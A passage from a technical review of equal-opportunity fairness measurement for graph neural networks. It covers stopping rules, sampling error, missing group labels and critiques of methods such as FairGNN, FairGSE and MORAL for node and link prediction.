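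Qian and colleagues compared three rules on two methods designed to reduce unfairness, NIFTY and FairGNN:

- **Fairest:** discard epochs whose accuracy or AUC is below a preset minimum, then choose the one with the smallest fairness gaps. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random person with label 1 above a random person with label 0.
- **Lowest loss:** choose the epoch with the smallest validation loss, the error that training tries to minimize.
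- **Highest AUC:** choose the epoch with the best validation AUC.

The resulting test values of ΔEO, in percentage points, were:

| Method and graph | Fairest | Lowest loss | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIFTY on German | 0.63 | 4.62 | 1.02 |
| NIFTY on Credit | 9.30 | 6.68 | 13.47 |
| FairGNN on NBA | 0.99 | 16.31 | 0.00 |
| FairGNN on Pokec-n | 9.99 | 10.42 | 9.87 |

On German, the lowest-loss rule gave a gap seven times as large as the fairest rule did, although accuracy was 69.2% under both. A second comparison of NIFTY on the same graph gave gaps of 0.21, 2.42 and 0.21. If the test set is a quarter of the 1,000 clients, it contains only about 50 women with good credit, and changing the prediction for one of them moves ΔEO by 2 points. All of these gaps are within sampling error of zero.

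The gap of 0.00 on the NBA graph is an extreme case. The model selected by the highest-AUC rule ranked players well, with an AUC of 79.8%, but identified none of the players with above-median salaries, so its TPR was zero in both groups. Its accuracy was 47.9%.

The choice of rule can also determine which method appears best. The paper that introduced NIFTY used the lowest-loss rule for NIFTY and the highest-AUC rule for FairGNN, so its comparison mixes the effects of the methods and the rules. Qian and colleagues propose a single rule for all methods. It selects the epoch with the smallest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO among those whose accuracy, AUC and F1 score (a combination of precision and TPR) are within 5% to 10% of the best values reached on the validation set.

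This makes comparisons fairer, but the validation gap is noisy. With a quarter of the NBA players in the validation set, its standard error is about 15 points. The smallest validation gap among hundreds of epochs may be small only by chance, so it is too optimistic to report.

Sasaki estimated how much of the variation in results came from the stopping rule rather than the fairness method or the GNN design. The three rules were to maximize accuracy, F1, or a score that also penalizes unfairness.

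| Type of graph | Share of variation in accuracy | Share of variation in ΔEO |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity graphs (Bail, Credit) | 2% | 49% |
| Social graphs (Pokec) | 7% | 30% |
| Knowledge graphs | 44% | 50% |

On the similarity graphs, the stopping rule hardly affected accuracy but affected ΔEO more than anything else did. A researcher who monitored only accuracy would not notice the rule's effect on ΔEO.

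### Five results for Pokec-n

Published results for an ordinary GCN on Pokec-n, without any fairness method, range from 2.4 to 12.9 points.

| Study | Nodes | Features | Training data | Accuracy | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Wang, 2021 | 66,569 | 59 | 500 labels | 70.5% | 12.8 |
| Qian and colleagues, 2024 | 66,569 | 69 | as in earlier studies | 70.2% | 11.6 |
| Ye and colleagues, 2025 | 66,569 | 266 | half of the nodes, or the default number of labels | 69.7% | 2.4 |
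| Sasaki, 2025 | 66,569 | 266 | 60% of the nodes | 89.1% | 5.5 |
| Sasaki, 2025 | 6,185 | 266 | 60% of the nodes | 66.5% | 12.9 |

Sampling error of 3 to 5 points could explain part of this range, but the studies also used different stopping rules. The two from 2025 gave the model more than four times as many features as Dai and Wang did, and probably many more training labels. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so the reason for the drop from 12.8 to 2.4 is unknown.

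The two studies may even use different labels. Ye and colleagues list 51% of labels as positive, while Sasaki's counts give 28% for a graph with the same numbers of nodes, edges and features. Sasaki's accuracy is also almost 20 points higher. The two studies may therefore have computed the TPR for different sets of users. Sasaki's other graph has the same name but less than a tenth of the nodes, and its gap is more than twice as large.

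Because of these differences, a method with a ΔEO of 3 points on Pokec-n would look much better than the GCN of 2021 but slightly worse than the GCN of Ye and colleagues. A comparison is meaningful only if the researchers retrain the ordinary model themselves under the same conditions.

The ± figures are not comparable either. Sasaki reports variances over five splits, where readers would normally expect standard deviations. The variance for the large Pokec-n graph is given as 0.09. If Sasaki calculated it from proportions and then multiplied by 100, the standard deviation is 3 points, roughly what would be expected from sampling error.

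### When group membership is unknown

Many people don't disclose the group membership that ΔEO requires. Dai and Wang cite a finding that only 14% of teenage Facebook users made their complete profiles public. Some methods can train a fair model without this information but still need it for testing. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) present one such method in *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes*.

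The usual approach is to evaluate the model only on people whose group is known, so the result may not hold for people who don't disclose their group. *Fairness Theatre* instead keeps people of unknown gender as a separate group. Its test set includes only 42 of them, so their rates are very uncertain.

Another approach is to infer the missing group labels. According to *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022), Meta has measured racial fairness by predicting race from zip codes. Errors in these predictions tend to shrink the measured gap because they mix the groups.

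Suppose 60 qualified people in group A have a TPR of 80% and 30 in group B have a TPR of 60%. A method that infers group membership wrongly places a random fifth of each group in the other. The inferred group A then contains 48 members of A and 6 of B, with a combined TPR of 78%. The inferred group B contains 24 members of B and 12 of A, with a combined TPR of 67%. The measured gap is 11 percentage points, just over half the true gap of 20.

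*Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* reports a case from the COMPAS data in which inferring race from surnames gave a measured disparity of 0.02, although the true disparity was above 0.10. The paper proves that the possible error in the measured disparity grows with both the inaccuracy of the inference and the size of the true disparity.

Non-random errors in inferring people's groups can create a gap where none exists. Suppose the TPR is 80% in both groups, so the lender accepts 48 of A's 60 qualified people and 24 of B's 30. The inference method misplaces only 6 of those 24 accepted people, putting them in A instead of B. The measured TPRs are then 54/66 (82%) and 18/24 (75%), a gap of 7 points, even though the method places 93% of the qualified people correctly. A method that misplaced a random fifth of each group would be less accurate,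 but on average it would correctly show no gap. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) cites a theoretical result by Awasthi and colleagues that an inference method's accuracy doesn't necessarily indicate how well it estimates the TPR gap.

This risk is particularly relevant to graphs. When sensitive homophily is high, a person's group can be inferred well from their neighbors' groups, but this method will misplace people in B whose contacts are mostly in A. A GNN also uses those contacts for its predictions, so it may treat these people more like members of A. The errors in the inferred groups would then be related to the errors in the predictions.

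Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, study this problem in health care, where records of race and ethnicity are often incomplete. They recommend using each person's probability of belonging to each group instead of assigning the person to one group. Someone with a 70% chance of belonging to A counts as 0.7 of a person in A's rates. Their example method estimates these probabilities from a person's surname and neighborhood.

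Weighting alone doesn't remove the bias. Wastvedt and colleagues derive a formula for it, which for a group's TPR becomes:

measured TPR − true TPR = [ T(1 − W) × e₁ − (1 − T)W × e₀ ] / P(group | y = 1)

Here T is the TPR for everyone and W is the weighted TPR for the group. Among qualified people, e₁ is the average error in the membership probabilities for those the model accepted, and e₀ is the same average for those it rejected. In the example with 6 misplaced people, e₀ is zero. For group B, e₁ is −6/72, because the method left out 6 of the 72 accepted people. With T = 0.80, W = 0.75 and P = 1/3, the formula gives −5 points, the difference between 75% and 80%.

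An auditor can't observe e₁ and e₀ without knowing the true groups. Wastvedt and colleagues therefore compute the corrected rate for a range of plausible values of e₁ and e₀ and combine this with a bootstrap to get a range of possible disparities. If that range includes zero, the auditor can't conclude that the groups differ.

### What to report alongside ΔEO

A reader can judge a published ΔEO if the paper also provides:

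- **The counts:** how many people with a true label of 1 the model identified and missed in each group, such as 54 and 20 in one group and 17 and 10 in the other.
- **The signed difference and its interval:** +10 points for the larger group, with a 95% interval of −10 to +30, and a warning that links between test nodes may make the interval too narrow.
- **The false-positive rates and overall accuracy**, which expose a model that predicts the same label for everyone.
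- **The decision rule:** the threshold, and which outcome the label 1 represents.
- **The data:** the version of the graph, the number of features and the number of training labels.
- **The stopping rule**, which should be the same for every model in a comparison and use only validation data.
- **The source of variation:** whether the ± figure comes from seeds or splits, and whether it is a standard deviation, a standard error or a variance.
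- **Group membership:** how the researchers determined it, how many people they left out, and a range of results if they inferred it.

The splits and seeds should be public as well. *Reproducibility study of FairAC* (2024), which re-ran experiments on a fairness method for graphs, found the same trends as the original paper but slightly different numbers. The researchers had to contact the original authors to get the seeds.

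Papers that compare two models should test both on the same nodes and report a confidence interval for the difference between their gaps. Because the same easy and hard nodes affect both gaps, much of the sampling error cancels out in the difference. On a small graph, this may be the only way to detect an improvement of a few percentage points.

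## Training graph models to narrow the gap

To narrow a gap in true-positive rates, a developer can change the model's representations, the graph's edges, the message-passing step, or the decisions based on the model's scores. Many published GNN methods take one of these approaches and report a lower ΔEO, but most train for demographic parity, which can leave a large equal-opportunity gap or create one.

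### An adversary that predicts the group

FairGNN (Dai and Wang, 2021) trains three networks together. A GNN classifier predicts the labels. A GCN, the estimator, predicts the group of each person who has not disclosed it. The third network, the adversary, predicts each person's group from h, the classifier's final representation of that person. If the adversary predicts well, h still contains information about the group, and training changes the classifier to remove it.

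The classifier and the estimator minimize the following total, while the adversary maximizes it:

L_C + L_E + αL_R − βL_A

- **L_C** is the classifier's error on people with known labels.
- **L_E** is the estimator's error on people with known groups.
- **L_R** is the absolute covariance between the estimated group and the predicted label, |Cov(ŝ, ŷ)|.
- **L_A** is the adversary's error in predicting the group from h.

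Because L_A has a minus sign, training the adversary reduces the adversary's error, while training the classifier increases it. α and β set the weight of fairness relative to accuracy. Adversarial training is often unstable, so Dai and Wang added L_R, which acts directly on the predictions.

The method needs group labels for only a few nodes. Dai and Wang supplied 200 labels in each Pokec graph and 50 in the NBA graph. On Pokec-z, the estimator reached an AUC of 0.80. When they replaced it with an MLP whose AUC was 0.69, the parity gap grew only slightly.

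Dai and Wang prove that the classifier satisfies demographic parity if training reaches its optimum, where h has the same distribution in both estimated groups. The proof assumes that the estimator does better than chance and that the estimated group is independent of h given a person's true group. They defend the independence assumption by noting that the two networks share no parameters. But both networks use the same edges, so their errors may be related.

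In the 2021 results on Pokec-n, ΔEO fell from 12.8 to 1.1 points, while accuracy fell only from 70.5% to 70.1%. Later comparisons by Ye and colleagues (2025) and in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) showed much less consistent effects. Each cell below gives ΔEO for a plain GCN, then for FairGNN.

| Graph | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 17.8 → 1.2 | | 13.9 → 8.9 |
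| Pokec-z | 9.1 → 1.7 | 2.1 → 2.6 | |
| Pokec-n | 12.8 → 1.1 | 2.4 → 2.7 | 2.8 → 2.1 |
| Credit | | 12.3 → 6.8 | 6.4 → 1.9 |
| German | | | 4.2 → 10.5 |
| Income | | | 13.0 → 1.9 |

Income is a graph of 14,821 people from US census data, in which the label is whether a person earns more than $50,000 and the sensitive attribute is race. FairGNN had a small gap on this graph, but its accuracy was 45.6%, compared with 63.8% for the GCN. On the Pokec graphs, the later GCNs already had such small gaps that sampling error could explain any of the differences.

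### Parity as the training target

Dai and Wang's theorem promises demographic parity and nothing about true-positive rates. A lender can satisfy parity exactly while treating qualified people very differently:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, accepted | 48 of 60 | 15 of 30 |
| Unqualified, accepted | 2 of 40 | 35 of 70 |
| All accepted | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| TPR | 80% | 50% |

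The parity gap is 0 and ΔEO is 30 points, because the lender has in effect drawn names from B by lot.

FairGNN's covariance term would not penalize these decisions. If π is one group's share of the population and the groups are known, then:

|Cov(s, ŷ)| = π(1 − π) × difference in average prediction

For the decisions in the table, the penalty is 0.25 × 0 = 0. The original loan decisions had a TPR of 80% in both groups but selection rates of 56% and 38%, so their penalty would be 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.045. The term therefore pushes the classifier from decisions that satisfy equal opportunity toward decisions that can violate it.

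Training for demographic parity can reduce ΔEO. If a model favors group A among both qualified and unqualified people, lowering A's scores relative to B's brings both the selection rates and the TPRs closer together. When the groups' base rates differ, however, equalizing selection rates can leave the TPRs unequal.

Papers on GNNs often blur this distinction. *FairGC* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on compressing graphs, calls both criteria "independence-based", although equal opportunity requires independence only among people whose true label is 1.

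Researchers may prefer parity partly because it is more convenient to train for. A parity penalty can use everyone whose group is known or estimated, which in Pokec-z means all 67,797 users, but a penalty on the TPR gap can use only people with a known label of 1. Dai and Wang trained on 500 labels in total, counting both 0s and 1s.

### Changing the edges

If edges within a group make group membership easier to detect, a developer can weaken them. SF-GNN, the method in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*, marks an edge as "bias-prone" if it meets two conditions:

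- Both people belong to the same group.
- At least one of them has many edges, or the two share a neighbor.

During training, the model drops each marked edge from a message-passing step with probability p and otherwise multiplies its message by γ. With p = 0.2 and γ = 0.8, a marked edge keeps 64% of its weight on average. Suppose a person has ten neighbors, eight of them from the person's own group, and the edges to those eight are marked. The group's share of the incoming weight then falls from 80% to 72% on average.

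The rule is also not very selective. A person has "many edges" if their degree is at or above a quantile that the researchers set between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.5, about half of all people qualify, and an edge meets the rule if it connects to at least one of them.

SF-GNN also adds a parity penalty to the training loss, equal to the difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities. The published ablation shows how much the results depend on this penalty. The columns give ΔEO for the full method, for versions without the penalty or the filtering, and for a version that filters the same number of edges at random.

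| Graph | Full method | No parity penalty | No filtering | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 9.1 | 14.0 | 19.4 | 9.2 |
| German | 6.4 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Credit | 2.8 | 17.4 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Income | 3.1 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Pokec-n | 3.3 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 3.9 |

On Credit and Income, the penalty accounts for most of the improvement. On German and Pokec-n, removing the penalty lowers ΔEO, although the paper's text describes its benefit as consistent. Random filtering gives nearly the same ΔEO as targeted filtering on NBA and Credit, so there is little evidence that the choice of edges matters on those graphs. The NBA figure has a standard deviation of 7.9 points over ten runs. The full method has a lower ΔEO than a plain GCN on three of the five graphs and a higher one on German and Pokec-n.

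Another approach replaces edges instead of weakening them. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (Wo, Liu et al., 2024) keeps a person's neighbors from the other group and swaps each same-group neighbor for the most similar person in the other group, if a close enough match exists. On Pokec-n, this raised the average number of cross-group neighbors from 0.73 to 8.13, out of about 16.5. An MLP then learns to predict the average of the new neighborhood from a person's own features, and the model adds the prediction to those features before ordinary message passing.

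When an adversary was also used, ΔEO for a GCN on Pokec-n fell from 2.9 to 0.8 points, and accuracy rose slightly, from 68.6% to 69.1%. The swapped edges are artificial and may join people who have never been in contact. Wo and colleagues say they aim to reduce the correlation between predicted labels and the sensitive attribute, which is again demographic parity.

### Changing message passing

Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairProp*, leave the edges alone and correct the representations after every message-passing step. They start from APPNP, a GNN in which an MLP first turns each person's features into a representation and the graph then smooths the results. In the formula below, H⁽⁰⁾ holds the MLP's output for everyone, and S is the matrix that averages over neighbors:

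H⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − γ) S H⁽ᵗ⁾ + γ H⁽⁰⁾

With γ = 0.1, each step takes 90% of a person's new representation from the averaged neighborhood and 10% from the MLP. FairProp then shifts everyone in a group by the same amount:

new h(v) = h(v) + overall average − average of v's group

If a feature averages 0.6 in A and 0.2 in B, and the groups are the same size, the shift subtracts 0.2 from everyone in A and adds 0.2 to everyone in B. Both groups then average 0.4, and the order of people within each group stays the same. The shift adds no parameters. Kariotakis and Konar prove that the repeated steps converge to the smoothest representation with equal group averages, given the MLP's output.

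On Pokec-n, FairProp reduced the parity gap from 6.6 to 0.2 points, while accuracy fell from 67.7% to 67.3%. On Credit, the gap fell from 3.5 to 0.4 points with almost no change in accuracy. On Bail, it fell from 18.4 to 3.5 points, but accuracy was only 67% with or without the correction, compared with about 62% for predicting 0 for everyone. The main comparisons measure parity, and Kariotakis and Konar leave equal opportunity to future work.

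A simple case shows why the extension isn't automatic. Suppose the final score averages 0.7 for qualified people and 0.3 for unqualified people in both groups, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the TPR is 84% in each group. Because 60% of A and 30% of B are qualified, the group averages are 0.54 and 0.42. Equalizing them subtracts 0.06 from every score in A and adds 0.06 to every score in B. The TPR becomes 76% in A and 90% in B, so the correction creates a gap of about 15 points.

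An equal-opportunity version would have to align the averages of qualified people instead. The labels of test nodes are unknown, so developers would need to estimate the shift from training nodes.

### Giving more weight to mistakes

The methods described so far require knowing which group at least some people belong to. *Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without this information. It relies on differences in the gradient of the loss, which measures how the error would change with a small change in the input. Among people the model misclassifies, this gradient often differs between groups, though not always. The groups' gradients were nearly separate on the German dataset but overlapped completely on Pokec-z.

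Grad2Fair has two stages:

1. Train a deliberately biased model by repeatedly fitting it to the people whose labels it predicts most confidently.
2. Find the people this model misclassifies, and compute the size of each one's gradient with respect to their own features. Rescale these sizes to values k between 0 and 1.
3. Train a new model in which each misclassified person counts 1 + λk times and everyone else counts once.

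The first step is the biased stage, and the other two make up the reweighting stage. Zhu and colleagues chose λ from values between 1 and 20, so one misclassified person can count as much as 21 others.

The approach depends on misclassified people coming mostly from the disadvantaged group. It gives extra weight to qualified people the model rejected and unqualified people it accepted, so it does not target the TPR specifically. With a GCN, ΔEO fell from 9.4 to 3.6 points on Credit and from 4.1 to 2.2 on Pokec-n. Zhu and colleagues left out the biased stage on both graphs, and on Credit they found that this improved both fairness and accuracy. The Credit result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points over five runs.

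### Acting on the true-positive rate directly

None of these graph methods directly constrains the TPR. A developer can do so by choosing a separate threshold for each group on labeled validation nodes, then applying those thresholds to an ordinary GNN's scores.

Adjusting thresholds can't restore information that message passing has removed. In the earlier example with averaged neighborhoods, the TPRs were 82% in A and 18% in B. Lowering the thresholds from 0 to −0.03 in A and −0.57 in B would give a TPR of 84% in both groups. But the FPR would be 65% in both, because averaging has blurred the difference between qualified and unqualified people. A model that ignored the neighbors would reach the same TPR with an FPR of 16%. The developer should therefore change the model before adjusting thresholds if a different design keeps more of each person's own information.

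A small graph has a small validation set, where the TPR gap is so noisy that thresholds that equalize the rates on that set may leave a large gap among people outside it.

Developers can also build the criterion into training. SF-GNN's penalty would target equal opportunity if it compared average predictions only among training nodes with a true label of 1. The penalty would then rise from 0 to 0.30 in the parity counterexample and fall from 0.18 to 0 for the original loan decisions. *FairGBM* already applies a similar constraint to tabular data by equalizing false-negative rates.

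Even a direct constraint on the TPR needs a check on the other errors, because a model can equalize the TPRs by accepting everyone.

### Small gaps from accepting almost everyone

Ye and colleagues found that several fairness methods come close to doing this. They compared seven published methods with a plain GCN and their own method, FairGSE. The clearest results are for the Credit dataset, where 78% of labels are positive. The TPRs below are calculated from the published accuracy and FPR, and all figures are percentages or percentage points.

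| Method | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | ΔEO | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 82 | 46.0 | 75.7 | 12.3 | 14.6 |
| EDITS | 78 | 42.7 | 73.4 | 9.7 | 11.5 |
| DAB-GNN | 93 | 78.4 | 77.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| FairGP | 96 | 84.7 | 78.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| FairSIN | 99.9 | 99.8 | 77.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| FairGSE | 80 | 41.5 | 75.1 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

Before training, EDITS changes the features and edges to make the groups' distributions more alike. DAB-GNN separates sources of bias and then aligns the groups. FairGP splits the graph into parts and limits the attention between them. FairSIN adds information from neighbors in the other group.

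FairSIN has the smallest gaps in the table and one of the highest accuracies, but it predicts 1 for nearly everyone. On this graph, 1 probably means "no default", in which case the model approves almost all customers, including almost everyone who will default.

ΔSP does not detect this because both selection rates are close to 100%, so they can differ only slightly. ΔEO does not detect it either, because both TPRs are also close to 100% and it excludes people whose true label is 0.

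The usual measures of accuracy don't reveal the problem either. Accepting every customer in Credit would give an accuracy of 77.9% and an F1 score of 87.6%, the same as FairSIN's. That F1 score is higher than the plain GCN's 84.0%. FairSIN's AUC of 72.0% looks normal because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. A higher threshold might make FairSIN useful again, but the gap at that threshold could be much larger.

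Ye and colleagues call this pattern the "FPR shortcut". FairVGNN, which masks features that reveal the group, also had a high FPR on Credit (91%), as did FairINV (71%), which looks for patterns that hold across inferred groups. The problem is less severe on the Pokec graphs, where only 51% to 54% of labels are positive, so accepting everyone would greatly reduce accuracy.

The same check helps with papers that omit the FPR. When 78% of labels are positive, accuracy and F1 together determine the FPR of a single model. From the average results of Zhu and colleagues on Credit, the estimated FPR is roughly 38% for the plain GCN and 60% for Grad2Fair, so part of the drop in ΔEO may come from accepting more people. There is better evidence of a real improvement with GIN, another GNN design, where ΔEO fell from 8.8 to 2.5 points while the estimated FPR rose only from about 39% to 44%.

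### FairGSE and its bound

FairGSE gives every existing edge a weight between 0 and 1 and learns these weights to maximize structural entropy, H(G). This entropy is higher when edge weight is spread evenly among the members of each group and when more of the weight lies on edges between groups. Another term in the loss keeps representations from the reweighted graph close to those from a reference graph, which starts as the original graph.

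The classifier makes its predictions from the reference graph. Each update moves the reference weights 0.01% of the way toward the learned ones, so after 1,000 updates about 90% of each weight would still come from the original graph.

Ye and colleagues state that this training limits both gaps:

ΔSP ≤ √(2(H_max − H(G))) and ΔEO ≤ √(2(H_max − H(G)))

H_max is the paper's formula for the largest possible structural entropy. In its proof, the paper treats H_max − H(G) as a limit on how much information a representation can contain about the group, then argues that little information implies a small ΔSP. For ΔEO, the paper states only that the bound "follows identically by conditioning on the label".

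That step needs a further assumption. A representation can contain no information about group membership overall and still contain some among people with the same label. This happens in the parity counterexample if the representation is the decision itself. Half of each group is accepted, so the decision contains no information about a person's group, yet ΔEO is 30 points. A valid argument would have to limit the information the representation contains about group membership among people whose true label is 1.

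The bound also has a problem that affects ΔSP, because H_max counts the uncertainty about a person's group in addition to the uncertainty about which node the person is. The node already determines the group, so H(G) always falls short of H_max by at least the entropy of the group attribute, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each group's share of the nodes. In Pokec-n, one group is 2.46 times the size of the other, so this entropy is 0.87 and the bound is at least 1.32, or 132 percentage points. No gap can exceed 100 points, so the bound is uninformative for Pokec-n and for any graph where the smaller group makes up at least 11% of the nodes.

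The inequality can be false when the smaller group is tiny. For example, a graph could have 9,900 people in A and 100 in B, with everyone having the same number of contacts and all of B's contacts in A. The inequality would then limit ΔEO to 44 points, but a model that keeps each person's own features could still accept everyone in B and nobody in A, making ΔEO 100 points.

Ye and colleagues give a similar bound for the FPR, in which r is the share of people with a true label of 0:

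FPR ≤ r/(1 + r) + √(2(H_max − H(G)))

In the same graph with r = 22%, this limits the FPR to 62%, but a model that accepts everyone has an FPR of 100%. The proof assumes the r/(1 + r) part instead of deriving it from the model's decisions.

The evidence for FairGSE is therefore experimental. On Credit, it reduced ΔEO by almost 9 points while the TPR and FPR stayed near those of the plain GCN, so it did not narrow the gap simply by accepting more people. When Ye and colleagues removed the part that learns edge weights, the gaps remained fairly small but the FPR rose sharply.

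The results on Pokec-n are less persuasive. ΔEO fell from 2.4 to 1.4 points, a difference well within sampling error. The FPR fell from 27.1% to 18.5%, but FairGP and FairGNN had FPRs of 19.0% and 19.1%. The 39% reduction in FPR that Ye and colleagues highlight matches a comparison with FairVGNN's 30.4%.

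## Equal opportunity when the prediction is a link

A social network that recommends friends or professional contacts makes predictions about pairs of people. Equal opportunity can still apply, but the groups are groups of pairs, and "merit" means that the two people in a pair are connected.

### Pairs as cases

In link prediction, each case is a pair of nodes, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of held-out links that the model recovers.

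Two groups of people, A and B, produce three types of pair: A–A, B–B and A–B. In general, m groups produce m(m + 1)/2 types, so ten age bands produce 55.

Dong and colleagues define equal opportunity for links as an equal true positive rate (TPR) for every type of node pair. They use scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, so the TPR for groups i and j is the average predicted probability over all true links between them. The gap is the largest difference between any two of these averages.

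Many studies use a coarser version, called dyadic fairness, which only separates links within groups from links across groups. Marey, Viard and Laclau (2026), in *k-hop Fairness*, write its equal-opportunity gap as:

ΔEO = | E(ŷ | s = s′, y = 1) − E(ŷ | s ≠ s′, y = 1) |

Here ŷ is the pair's predicted score, s and s′ are the two people's groups, and E is an average.

### What the coarse version hides

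Suppose a model recovers these links:

| Type of pair | True links | Recovered | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–A | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| B–B | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| All within a group | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| A–B | 50 | 35 | 70% |

The coarse gap is zero, but the gap between A–A and B–B links is 50 points, and people in B are worse off. If each link counts once for each person it connects, the model recovers 84% of the connections of people in A (143 of 170) and 52% of those of people in B (67 of 130).

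Comparing people in this way can miss a different problem, which is that the model recovers fewer of the links between groups than within them. If the model recovered 90% of A–A and B–B links but only 50% of A–B links, and there were equal numbers of A–A and B–B links, people in A and B would have the same rate. The coarse version would detect the gap between 90% and 50%. Comparing all three types of pair detects both problems.

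Pooling is especially risky when one type of link is rare. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (Mattos, Lina and Silva, 2025) uses a version of the Credit graph in which 86% of links are within one age group and 2% are within the other. A model that recovered 80% of the common type and none of the rare type would still have a pooled within-group TPR of 78%. Calculating a separate TPR for each type avoids this, but the rare type's TPR has a large sampling error because there are few test links.

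### Does the criticism of parity apply to true-positive rates?

In a November 2025 paper, Mattos and colleagues criticized demographic parity between within-group and cross-group links, arguing that pooling the within-group links hides differences between A–A and B–B links. The same criticism applies to the coarse ΔEO, as the example shows, but not to the definition that compares every type of pair.

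They also object that parity ignores rank, although users pay most attention to the top of a list. In one of their examples, three top-ten lists could have the same parity gap. One list contains too many A–A links, another has the right mix but puts within-group links first, and the third has both the right mix and a fair order.

The objection about rank applies to both versions of ΔEO. Suppose every true within-group link scores 0.91 and every true cross-group link scores 0.90. The average scores differ by 0.01, yet all the true within-group links rank above the true cross-group links. The TPRs are 100% and 0% if the list ends between the two kinds of link, but they are equal if the list is long enough to include both, whatever the order.

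*Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2020) solves this problem with a stricter definition of equal opportunity. The definition requires equal TPRs at every threshold, which means that true positives must have the same distribution of scores in every group. The scores of 0.91 and 0.90 would violate this requirement at any threshold between them.

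Mattos and colleagues also point out that standard GNNs can give identical representations to nodes in symmetric neighborhoods, even if those neighborhoods contain different groups. Fair node representations therefore don't guarantee fair predictions for pairs of nodes, whichever criterion a developer uses.

### Matching the mix of past links

As an alternative to parity, Mattos and colleagues use a measure from research on search rankings called NDKL:

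NDKL = (1/Z) × Σ D(π̂ₖ ‖ π) / log₂(k + 1)

The sum runs over every position k in the list. π is the share of each type of pair in the original graph, π̂ₖ is its share among the top k recommendations, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the shares match. Dividing by the logarithm gives early positions more weight, and Z is the sum of the weights.

NDKL doesn't check whether the recommended links are real, so it is not a measure of equal opportunity. The two are related, however. If a list has K recommendations and the test set has N true links in the same mix as the graph, then for each type of pair:

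TPR = (K/N) × (share of list / share of graph) × precision

When the shares match, the TPRs are equal only if precision is also equal. If 90% of the A–A recommendations and 45% of the B–B recommendations are correct, the TPR for A–A links is twice the TPR for B–B links, even if the NDKL is zero.

Their method, MORAL, trains a separate model for each type of pair and then merges the results into one list. At each position, it chooses the type that brings the list's mix closest to the graph's, and adds the highest-scoring remaining pair of that type. If the graph has 50% A–A, 30% B–B and 20% A–B links, the first three pairs in the list are A–A, B–B and A–B, in that order.

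On six graphs, MORAL had NDKL values of 0.01 to 0.04, and 80% to 100% of its top 1,000 recommendations were correct. Some other methods were just as accurate but much less balanced. On the Credit graph, for example, UGE had perfect precision and an NDKL of 0.80.

In *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (August 2026), Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues confirmed the three main claims: pooled parity can hide differences between types of pair, NDKL detects them, and MORAL reduces them with little loss of accuracy. But they first had to correct the published code, which calculated the target mix from people instead of pairs and parity from the group of only one person in each pair. The merging step also compared raw counts with shares.

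The original paper greatly understated the precision of at least one competing method. DetConstSort, a re-ranking method, had a precision of 0.00 on Credit in that paper and 1.00 in the reproduction. In the reproduction, its precision matched MORAL's to two decimals on all six graphs, and its NDKL was only slightly higher, at 0.01 to 0.03 compared with 0.00 to 0.01. MORAL had a clearer advantage on another rank-aware measure that it does not directly optimize. When Oldenburg and colleagues divided people into up to ten age bands, MORAL remained accurate but matched the mix less closely.

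### Pairs several steps apart

In March 2026, Marey and colleagues raised a different objection to the coarse version. A model can close the gap by predicting more cross-group links where the groups already mix, while leaving a segregated cluster as isolated as before.

They therefore compare pairs at a fixed distance, such as friends of friends, who are two steps apart. For a typical member of each group, they calculate how strongly the model favors links to members of a given group at that distance. The gap is the largest difference between groups. This measure doesn't use true labels, so it can conflict with equal opportunity.

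They then adjusted a GCN's scores to reduce the gap at a chosen distance. The table gives ΔEO in percentage points for three ordinary models and for the GCN after a correction at two steps.

| Graph | Node2Vec | GraphSAGE | GCN | Corrected GCN | AUC of GCN, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polblogs | 26 | 6 | 9 | 40 | 0.89 → 0.61 |
| Facebook | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.93 → 0.93 |
| Pokec | 5 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 0.76 → 0.69 |
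| Citeseer | 8 | 5 | 4 | 18 | 0.63 → 0.50 |
| Synthetic | 31 | 21 | 27 | 2 | 0.75 → 0.50 |

ΔEO rose on three graphs and fell on two. The large drop on the synthetic graph doesn't count as a success because the AUC there was 0.50, no better than guessing. Correcting pairs two steps apart hurts link prediction because many of the test links join friends of friends. Correcting pairs one step apart had no effect on ΔEO or AUC because the model had already seen those links in training.

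### Past links as a standard of merit

Repayment is reasonable evidence that a borrower deserved the loan, but a link is much weaker evidence that two people should be connected. A missing link may only mean that they never met. Equal opportunity protects only pairs with a label of 1, so it doesn't protect people who would benefit from a connection they don't have.

Equal opportunity can also preserve segregation. Only about 5% of the links in Pokec-z cross regions. A model that recovered 80% of the links of every type would satisfy equal opportunity perfectly, but about 95% of its correct recommendations would still be within a region. MORAL has the same limitation because it copies the graph's existing mix of link types. Oldenburg and colleagues say this should be understood as an aim to avoid amplifying past bias, not to correct it.

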